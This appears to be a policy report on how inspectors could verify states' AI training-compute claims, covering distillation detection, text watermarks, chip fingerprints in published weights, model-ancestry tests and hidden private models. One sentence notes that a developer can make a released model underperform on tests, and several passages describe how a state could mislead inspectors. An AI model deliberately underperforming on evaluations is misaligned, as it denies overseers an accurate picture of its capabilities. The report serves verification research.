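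The test by Rawat and colleagues has a more serious problem with the teachers at issue in 2026, because American companies often hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the test no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. The test also needs a version of the student from before the distillation. When Jang and colleagues used a version that had already learned from R1, the test identified R1 for only 3 of 12 models on mathematics questions.

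Existing models have also learned from one another to an unknown extent. Rawat and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the list of R1's possible teachers. But for GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI, the top candidates were R1 and the same Alibaba model. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. The researchers suggest that o1 may have influenced all the others, and call their results preliminary, partly because they had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

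A cheating state could also benefit if its secret teacher had itself been trained on Claude's outputs, because investigators testing the student might then identify Claude as the teacher.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

The teacher company can watermark its text in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, and it normally picks one at random. With the watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers can't tell the difference, but anyone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text.

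A student trained on watermarked text picks up a slight bias towards the watermark's word choices. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) detected this bias when only 1% of the training data was watermarked. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵, so a student that had never seen the watermark would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests.

Detection is less certain across many kinds of student. *Watermark Basins* (2026) distilled 1,200 students with 24 designs. With a false-alarm limit of one in 1,000, its new test detected 45% of them and an older test detected 1.3%. In a separate experiment on a single design, the new test detected 96% to 100% of students, but with a false-alarm limit of one in 20. At that limit, an inspector who screened many honest models would wrongly flag about 5% of them.

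A mark can even pass to a student that never sees the teacher's writing. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, yet the student acquired a detectable pattern in how it solved problems and presented its answers. Further training did not remove the pattern, though a targeted attempt weakened it. This could matter because Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers.

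Claude's watermark can't settle the 2026 distillation accusations. Anthropic announced it in August for future models, with older ones to follow, but the exchanges the company had counted in the alleged campaigns took place no later than July. The watermark is also weak in code and factual statements, where often only one choice is correct, and coding was among the campaigns' main targets.

Watermarked text on the web will also make distillation harder to prove. About 190 organisations have signed a European code of practice that requires AI providers to mark generated text. As marked text spreads online, a developer that trains on web pages may pick up some of Claude's watermark without ever using Claude.

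An inspector would probably have to use the detection service Anthropic plans to offer, because publishing the key would let others forge the watermark. The check would then depend on the accuser, but the inspector could test the company's honesty by submitting the student model's texts mixed with unrelated ones, all unlabelled. The service might still miss the watermark, since it would be designed to recognise Claude's own text and the trace in a student's text is much fainter.

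### What access records add

The teacher company's records are the best evidence of which model a customer used and how much text that customer received. Anthropic says it used request data to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic has "high confidence" in these attributions but gives no error rate, and outsiders can't calculate one without the records.

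A neutral inspector would need to see the records in confidence and compare them with records from cloud or payment companies that have no stake in the dispute. A published summary is not enough. For example, the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI states that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

Even perfect records show only that a company received text, which it may have used to evaluate its own model or write software. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that could help show whether the company trained on the text. It scores how likely a student is to have trained on the teacher's answer to a given question. In one dataset, it ranked a question used in training above an unused one about 86% of the time, while the standard methods did no better than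 guessing. An inspector could take thousands of questions from the access records, add similar questions that were never sent to the teacher, and see whether the method separates the two groups.

### Did the teacher make the difference?

None of these methods measures how much the student gained. Rawat and colleagues picked the right teacher for 19 students, whose scores on the GSM8K mathematics test had improved by between 0.3 and 15 percentage points. In another experiment, their method could identify the teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples.

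A state with a secret domestic teacher could therefore mislead inspectors by adding a little of Claude's writing to the model's training data. The inspectors' test would correctly detect Claude, and the state could then falsely credit Claude with everything the model can do.

Distillation can improve a student substantially while leaving only a faint trace. One student that learned from Llama 3.3 70B gained 12 points on GSM8K. Yet when Rawat and colleagues tested for distillation without assuming that the teacher was among the candidates, they detected only one of that teacher's seven students.

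To measure the teacher's contribution, an inspector would need a controlled comparison:

1. Take a saved version of the model from just before it trained on the teacher's text.
2. Train one copy exactly as the developer did.
3. Train another copy with the same settings and compute, but replace the teacher's text with an equal amount from other sources.
4. Repeat both runs several times, since results vary by chance, and test all the copies on questions that neither the student nor the teacher could have seen.

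*TextSeal* (2026) used a small version of this design to study a watermark. It compared a base model with students trained on watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the same teacher. All the students did 10% to 15% better than the base model on GSM8K, and the watermark made no significant difference. Some of that gain might have come from training on any worked solutions, so an inspector needs the copy trained on replacement text to isolate the teacher's contribution.

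If the inspector replaces the teacher's text with poor text, the teacher will seem to have contributed more than it did. The fairest substitute is probably the best material the developer could have made within its declared compute.

The inspector can then convert the difference into compute. Suppose a model has a compute discrepancy of a factor of 10, and the copy without Claude's text scores 0.2 lower on capability, which is equivalent to a factor of about 3.3 in training compute. Claude's text would explain a factor of about 3.3 of the discrepancy and leave a factor of about 3 for other causes.

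Only the developer has the saved version, the training data and the code, so an accuser can't run this comparison alone. The compute needed depends on when the model learned from the teacher. Repeating the distillation of R1's 32B student would take very little. If a developer had mixed the teacher's text into the pre-training of a model like V3, each copy would need more compute than the draft treaty allows for a new training run. Inspectors could use smaller models instead, but the gains from distillation vary so much between students that the results might not apply to the full-size model.

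Inspectors can identify the teacher more easily if the developer hands over its training text. They can look for the watermark in that text, where it is much stronger than in the student's writing, and ask the teacher company to match samples against its records. The watermark check would work even if the developer had bought the text from a reseller. An honest developer might still refuse to share the text, because it would prove that the developer had broken the foreign company's terms of service. The developer would be more likely to share it if the agreement barred inspectors from passing it to that company or its government, but then inspectors could not ask the company to match the samples.

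## What do published weights reveal about the hardware behind a model?

If a developer has published a model's weights, an inspector can look for signs of the chips that created them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue searched open models for a hardware fingerprint, a numerical trace in the weights that shows which type of chip created their starting values. Six recent models from four Chinese companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require an American licence for export to China.

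A fingerprint in a model's published weights can give a clue to which machines the developer used to train it, though not to how much it used them. This complements a capability score, which can suggest that the developer used more compute than it declared but doesn't help identify the machines.

### How a chip's design affects the starting values

Before training begins, software fills the model's parameters with small random-looking numbers. A formula generates them from a single number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, which lets engineers repeat an experiment exactly.

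A large model needs billions of these numbers, so the chip splits the job among many threads, which work in parallel. In PyTorch, the software DePue examined, the seed gives each thread its own list of numbers, and the threads take turns to fill the available positions. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares the threads to writers filling a long row of boxes. A tiny chip with three threads (A, B and C) and another with four (A to D) would fill the first eight positions like this:

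| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The second number on A's list goes in position 4 on the first chip and position 5 on the second chip. Anyone who knows the seed can therefore work out the number of threads from the numbers' positions.

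The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. For a large set of parameters, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core:

| Chips | Nvidia generation | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

### Recovering the layout after training

Training changes most of a model's starting values, but it changes some much less than others. A language model has a row of parameters for every token in its vocabulary, and the row for a token that never appears in the training text can stay almost unchanged. Owen writes that the other parameters keep only a weak relationship to their starting values, but that DePue could still measure it.

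The search had four steps:

1. Choose a seed and a number of threads, and generate the starting values they would produce.
2. Compare these values with the traces that survive in the published weights.
3. Repeat this for other seeds and thread counts, and keep the combination that fits best.
4. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.

The fourth step matters because the search covered about 6 trillion combinations, and some will fit fairly well by luck. DePue measured each fit in sigma, the typical size of a random fluctuation. A random combination exceeds 7 sigma about once in 800 billion tries, so a search of this size should produce several such matches by chance. Unemployment Labs estimates that the strongest chance match would be about 8 sigma. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual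 test in the report reached 20.

DePue also reproduced two of the matches on real chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that ordinary PyTorch on a B300 recreated 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, 445 of them bit for bit. An H100 could not recreate them. Only 13 rows had survived for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a GB200 reproduced all of them. Thirteen rows is a small number, but each row in a model of this size usually holds thousands of numbers.

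### Which models matched which chips

All four companies switched from Hopper to Blackwell, most of them within a few months in 2026.

| Company | Latest model to match Hopper | Models that matched Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, 148 cores); V4-Pro (April 2026, 152 cores) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026, 152 cores); Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026, 152 cores) |
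| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, 148 cores) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, 152 cores) |

Other Chinese developers had apparently not switched. Among the models DePue could read, the newest from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in that model.

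DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and its results agreed with them every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report mentions the GB200 for one phase of training and whose weights have the 152-core layout. With only 24 models, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. A larger test would be difficult because developers rarely disclose their training hardware, as Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) found in a survey of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform.

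The sigma values show that the matches are not coincidences, but another chip with the same layout would produce equally strong matches. DePue found one, AMD's MI300X, which an operator can set up to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units. To tell the two manufacturers' chips apart, he used small differences in how they carry out a single calculation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 377 of the surviving values should differ between the two. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these and AMD's in none.

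The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue thinks it very unlikely that they were trained on AMD chips, because the company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. Whether the chips were AMD's or Nvidia's would matter little to American export officials, since the MI300X is also restricted. But under an agreement that required states to register their chips, an inspector might look for undeclared Nvidia chips when the model had been trained on AMD ones.

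### From starting values to training

The fingerprint shows which type of chip created the starting values, but a developer can then copy those values to other machines for training. One Blackwell chip is enough to leave the fingerprint, so the fingerprint alone can't show whether the developer had one such chip or thousands.

News coverage has often blurred this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the evidence strong and describes the chips as having trained the models. DePue's summary says the fingerprint supports this inference but doesn't prove it, though his list of findings also says the six models "read as Blackwell-trained".

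The inference is reasonable because the 24 developers' hardware disclosures described, at least in part, the chips they used for training. The fingerprints agreed with these disclosures, so developers seem normally to create the starting values on the same type of chip that they train on. However, a state that is breaking an agreement might not follow this practice. DeepSeek may also complicate the inference. Hugging Face notes that the company is widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its technical reports and could have used both Ascend chips and another type.

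The weights also don't show where the chips were. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries over the internet, which can be legal. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who points out that export controls restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it. In his example, a customer in Shenzhen logs in to chips in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance". So DePue does not claim that any of the companies broke export law.

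An agreement on training compute would need explicit rules for rented chips. If it covered only computing inside a state's borders, a company's training run in Malaysia might not have to be declared. If it covered all computing by a state's companies, the state would have to declare the run, and inspectors could ask the foreign data centre for its records.

The method also can't settle the older argument over whether DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800s it declared or, as critics suspected, on smuggled H100s. Both chips have 132 cores, so they leave the same fingerprint.

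The fingerprint would be more useful if a state declared the wrong chip generation. If a state declared its training in Hopper chip-hours but had used chips twice as fast, an inspector who converted those hours into compute could get half the true figure. A Blackwell fingerprint would reveal that something was wrong with the declaration, even if the chip-hour total was accurate.

A developer that knew about these traces could remove or disguise many of them before publishing the weights, so their absence is weak evidence of innocence.

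### Estimating the number of chips

Unemployment Labs also estimates how many chips each run would have needed if all the training had run on Blackwell chips. It gives no separate estimate for Kimi K3.1-Pro because that model may be K3 with more post-training.

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
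| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

DePue based these numbers on training compute, not on the fingerprints. He calculated each model's compute from its active parameters and training tokens, then divided it by the work one chip could do during the run at 35% utilisation. He assumed a run of two to three months for most of the models, and six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The top of each range is 8 to 18 times the bottom, and Owen reports that DePue has little confidence in the estimates. Antipov gives higher estimates of about 4,500 chips for K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro. Antipov's total for the five runs is 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000.

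As a check, DePue applied the calculation to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the calculation assumes 35% utilisation, which is also what V3's published figures imply at the chip's 16-bit speed, so the match is little evidence of how accurate the calculation is for runs on newer chips.

The estimates can't show that a developer understated its compute either, because they depend on the developer's own token counts.

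DePue puts the cost of the chips for all five runs at more than half a billion dollars, assuming about $70,000 per chip. He took this price from a Wall Street Journal report about some 36,000 Blackwell chips that were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. That number is about four times the upper best estimates for the five runs combined, so runs of this size could fit in rented data centres abroad.

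### Earlier accusations and replies

The press and American officials had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips, without publishing technical evidence. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled chips. According to unnamed sources, the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that allowed their sale. After server companies had inspected the installations, smugglers reportedly dismantled the equipment and shipped the chips to China. China Money Network reports that Nvidia called this "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it. DeepSeek did not respond.

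Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that, in February 2026, a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before release. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that Nvidia declined to comment and that DeepSeek again did not respond. If the official meant V4, released in April, DeepSeek left at least this trace in the weights.

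In July, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He thought Moonshot had probably used them for training. By then, the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

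DePue's results support the claims in these accusations about the type of chip. Kratsios named the GB300 four months before DePue found its layout in K3, and the two relied on different evidence. But the fingerprint can't show whether DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia, or whether Moonshot bought or rented its chips. Both questions matter for export law, and the public still has only the officials' statements about them.

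The replies from Nvidia and DeepSeek predate DePue's report. Four days after the report was published, Antipov wrote that nobody had independently confirmed all its conclusions. DePue has published his code and samples of the weights, so other researchers can repeat part of the work. His former job at a competitor of the companies he investigated therefore matters less.

### Traces in a model's answers

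Chips can also leave traces in a model's output. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order varies between chips and between software. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifying the chip that runs a model from the model's behaviour, so that customers could check whether a seller was using the advertised hardware.

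The forum post *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes tests of dozens of combinations of hardware and software. In nearly all cases, a given set-up gave exactly the same results every time, while the differences between set-ups were consistent. The post suggests using these differences to monitor data centres under a treaty. The tests identify the machine that ran a finished model, which may not be the one that trained it. Inspectors who re-run part of a declared job could still use them to check that the recorded results came from the declared type of chip.

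### Does a new model continue an old one?

The starting values can also suggest whether one model is a later version of another. Kimi K3.1-Pro began from the same seed as K3, so DePue suspects that it is a later version of the same model. Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash probably came from a new training run, despite the small change in version number, because it matches Blackwell while Ling-3.0-flash matches Hopper.

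A model can also combine old and new parts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, uses weights from the Hopper period but contains a small part that matches the B200 or B300. An inspector who tested only that part would wrongly conclude that the whole model was new.

Researchers have developed more general ancestry tests, mostly to help companies show that somebody has copied their models. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on untrained models favouring some tokens over others. When the researchers fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained model, about a fifth of the tokens in its vocabulary accounted for its predictions on 80% of the inputs. Which tokens it favoured depended on the random seed used to set its starting values. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) explains that these values push the model's internal representations of different tokens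 in a common direction, which the seed determines.

Training changes these preferences almost completely, but a very weak correlation remains, of about 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The *SeedPrints* test looks for this remainder:

1. Give both models the same random inputs. These are random numbers instead of real tokens, so neither model can have memorised them.
2. For each model, find the outputs that get the lowest average scores, and keep those that appear on both lists.
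3. For each of these outputs, check whether the two models rank the random inputs in a similar order.
4. Compare the similarity with that of unrelated random numbers, and report a common ancestor if the p-value is below 0.01.

The test linked each of four trained models to its own starting version, with p-values from 0.007 to less than one in a billion. Models that began from different seeds gave p-values between 0.21 and 0.68, so the test correctly found no link. It was nearly perfect on a benchmark of 696 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and did as well as the best older method.

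*AWM* (2025) compares models' weights directly. It first matches the rows of one model to those of the other, so rearranging the rows should not hide a relationship. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly in a set of 150 pairs, and it still worked after up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount DeepSeek used to train V3.

The published version of *SeedPrints* argues that older fingerprints are unreliable during large-scale pre-training because they depend on features that appear only after a lot of training. This is consistent with *AWM*'s result, which mainly concerns finished models and their descendants. An inspector would usually compare finished models too, so both tests could be useful.

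### What ancestry adds to a compute check

One use of ancestry tests is to stop a state from splitting a large run into several smaller ones. Suppose an agreement forbids any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A state declares a model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and, a year later, a "new" one trained with the same amount. If an ancestry test shows that the second continues the first, the inspector should add the two together. The total of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is over the limit.

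Tracing a model's ancestry can also clear an honest developer of suspicion. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that a company's name on a model identifies who released it but not everything that went into it. The 32B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 seems far too capable for the roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP used in the distillation, but it started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose training took more than 1,000 times as much compute. If DeepSeek hadn't disclosed the starting model, an ancestry test could have found the connection, and the inspector could have added Alibaba's compute to the estimate.

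At a p-value threshold of 0.01, the tests will flag about one unrelated pair in a hundred as related, so an inspector who compares a new model with a hundred older ones should expect one false match. Engineers also often reuse seeds, and two models with the same design and seed can start from identical values even if the developer trained them separately. A state could therefore describe a complete new run as a small update to an old model and point to the shared seed as evidence. Comparing the weights directly should help, because a real update normally stays much closer to the earlier model than a new run does.

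These ancestry tests shouldn't detect distillation from text, because the student copies the teacher's answers and none of its weights, so they would miss a secret domestic teacher. They would also miss a secret ancestor, since the inspector needs both models' weights to compare them.

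## What can be inferred when the strongest models are not released?

Capability scores, hardware fingerprints and ancestry tests all need a model to examine. If a state keeps its best model private, an inspector can test only the weaker ones it releases. The results show the minimum the state is capable of, but they can't rule out greater capability.

An inspector can learn much more from a surprisingly good model than from the absence of one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an inspector initially sees a 20% chance that a state has secretly trained a large model. Suppose also that four in five cheating states would keep such a model private, and that one in twenty honest states would release a surprisingly good model. The probability of cheating then rises to 50% if a surprisingly good model appears, but falls only to 17% if none does.

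### Why more testing doesn't help

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe a similar asymmetry mathematically. They place AI systems on a scale of how dangerous they are and assume that testers have tests for different levels. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects. A test for a level above the system's true one always fails, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If yₜ is the true level and ŷ is the estimate, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is:

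P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y to yₜ

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests at each level. If r is the same at every level, the estimate is too low by about 1/r on average, so doubling the sensitivity halves the error.

This estimation model assumes that testers can run the system. If a state withholds its best model, r is zero between the best released model and the best private one, and so is the integral over that range. The estimate therefore can't rise above the level of the released model, however thoroughly the inspector tests it. A developer can also make a released model underperform on tests, which lowers the estimate further.

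Comparisons between countries have the same limitation. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Those figures would be the same if a Chinese developer had a private model as good as the best American ones. If catch-up progress is sixfold a year, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute would be expected to trail by eight months. The reported lag is close to that, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the state is hiding its best work.

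### How far ahead private models can be

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. An internal model produced the results, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Someone who had tested only OpenAI's public models could not have measured the internal model's capabilities.

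Later that month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an independent index of model capability with a score of 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Only selected users had access to it. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as a small group of cyber defenders. Carbon scored nine points higher than Gemini 4 Argon, which had reached paying users two weeks earlier, so an inspector with an ordinary subscription would have underrated Google's capability by nine points.

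Release schedules can also make steady progress inside a company look like a sudden jump. For more than seven months before Argon, Google released new proprietary models only in its smaller Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points on an earlier version of the index, 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 more than Google's previous larger model. A program that looks for breaks in a trend might report a sudden acceleration, even if Google's private models had improved steadily.

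Developers rarely say when they finished training a model, so most of the evidence on delays covers only part of the time between training and release:

| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Safety work and revision before release | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training to release | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use to announcement | At least 6 weeks |
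| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected users to paying users | About 2 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Public access online to open weights | 11 days |

The GPT-4 figure comes from *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study. The range for Sonnet follows from Amodei's remark in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, assuming he meant the first version, released in June 2024. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the figure for Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They also say that leading companies generally use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. The date for Kimi K3's weights comes from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of how withholding models affects their spread.

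Such delays can noticeably affect a compute estimate. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points on its capabilities index, or about 2 points a month. If each point corresponds to about 25% more compute, an inspector who tests a public model will infer about half the compute implied by the score of a private model that is six weeks ahead, and about a fifteenth if the private model is six months ahead. Much of that difference would come from better methods, though. The compute used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, which is a factor of only about 2.2 in six months.

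Delays may also get longer, or some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company can use a model internally for its entire lifetime. Of the 20 participants in the interview study who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. These are guesses from a small group, but companies have a plausible reason to withhold such models, since selling one also makes it available to competitors.

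### What different kinds of release leave visible

A state or company can release part of what it has, and what an inspector can learn depends on which part.

| What the developer releases | What an inspector can examine | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Indirect signs only | The model's existence, size and abilities |
| A smaller model trained from a private one | The smaller model | The larger model and its training compute |
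| A version with some abilities blocked | The model's other abilities | Its abilities in the blocked subjects |
| The full model, after a delay | The full model, but late | Any newer model, and perhaps when training ended |
| The model to state users only | What those users reveal by their actions | Nearly everything else |

Releasing a smaller model makes commercial sense. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to train a large base model, distil it into cheaper ones and sell only those. The large model would cost too much to serve, and selling it would let competitors distil it. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it released two Llama 4 models and only previewed Behemoth, their larger teacher model. Outsiders knew to ask about Behemoth's compute because Meta had announced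 it, but a state hiding a domestic teacher model would not announce it.

A developer can also give the public and selected users different versions of a model. mythos.one, an unofficial website, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but that Fable, the public version, passes risky questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Anthropic has good safety reasons for this, but an inspector who tested Fable's hacking skills would be measuring the older model, and would need access to Mythos to find out what the newer one can do.

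Late release also helps a cheating state, because inspectors make a larger allowance for better methods as time passes and usually know only the release date. A state could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, use it privately for a year and then present it as new. If inspectors assume that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a declaration of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would look normal. The latest events the model can describe may indicate when the developer collected its data, but the developer can add newer text before release. Dated training records would be better evidence if inspectors could confirm that they were genuine.

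Outsiders can still learn something about a model with limited access if an independent tester is among its users. Artificial Analysis found, for example, that Carbon answered 58% of factual questions correctly, 10 percentage points more than Argon. The improvement might come from a larger model or more training text. But Google charges the same price for both models, and the rate of false answers also rose, from 4% to 11%, so Carbon may just have guessed more often. If only a state's own agencies had access, an inspector wouldn't have even this ambiguous evidence.

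### Indirect signs of a private model

An inspector who can't test a model can still look for its effects. Scientific results are among the clearest, because experts can check them without access to the model. OpenAI reported progress on 372 problems in one day, which no group of mathematicians is likely to do, but it also said that a model had done the work. A state that wanted to hide its model could publish a few results at a time under the names of its own researchers, or withhold them.

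An inspector can infer little about training compute, even from openly credited results. A model can solve harder problems if it has more time and more attempts, and a published proof doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it. OpenAI's manuscripts demonstrate a private capability, but an inspector couldn't tell from them whether the model took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

A state that uses an unreleased model to find software flaws may leave public traces, depending on what it does with those flaws. According to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a company blog post, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave a group of outside organisations access so they could repair such flaws. Repairs on this scale would attract attention even if nobody mentioned a model. A state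 planning attacks would keep the flaws secret, and outsiders might see only an unusual number of successful break-ins.

Those break-ins would be weak evidence of a private model, because attackers can do a lot with public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Epoch also found that open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months. An inspector would therefore have to show that even skilled people using the best model the attackers could have downloaded or rented could not have carried out the operation.

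An unusually good product may be a sign of an unreleased model, but an inspector should first check whether the service secretly passes requests to a foreign model, as Moonshot allegedly did with Claude. A company's own productivity is another possible sign. Epoch AI examined code contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. Epoch treats this as a sign that AI is helping them, but the figures can't show whether the help came from a private model or one that OpenAI also sells.

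Leaks and staff accounts are more useful because they can point to a particular model. An accidental leak revealed Mythos in late March 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced it. But staff had been using the model for about a month by then, so an inspector relying on the leak would have learned of it late. Participants in the interview study also mentioned insiders leaking milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Staff in a small military programme would probably leak and boast less, because they could go to prison for it.

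Companies also volunteer some information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was widely used internally during its later development and made staff four times as productive on average. Anthropic also published a detailed report on the model, its *System Card* (2026), which calls it the company's most capable to date. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published such a report without selling the model. These disclosures help outsiders judge what an open company can do, but a state that is violating a treaty has no reason to be as forthcoming.

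Even an outsider with access to a company may not be able to share the evidence they find there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the evaluation organisation's investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival government would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing this evidence, which it might be unwilling to do in a treaty dispute.

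### Why punishing surprising models would discourage publication

These methods work best when developers habitually publish. Open weights allow fingerprint and ancestry tests, papers help inspectors judge whether a method is new, and published compute figures give inspectors models to compare against. All of this publishing is voluntary, and a treaty could easily discourage it.

Suppose that publishing a model is worth $100 million to an honest developer in sales and reputation, and that a false accusation would cost it $500 million in sanctions and lost business. The developer should publish only if its chance of being accused is below 20%. A typical developer might have a 5% chance, which makes the expected cost of an accusation $25 million, so it publishes. A developer that has found a much more efficient training method might have a 40% chance. Its expected cost is $200 million, more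 than publishing is worth, so it does better to keep the model private or release a weaker one.

A treaty that penalised surprisingly capable models would therefore lead some of the most efficient honest developers to withhold theirs. It would have less effect on a state that wanted a secret model for its armed forces, since that state wouldn't plan to release the model anyway. It might deter a company from cheating if the company needed customers, which would be a benefit. But the company could still use the model internally or sell a smaller one trained from it.

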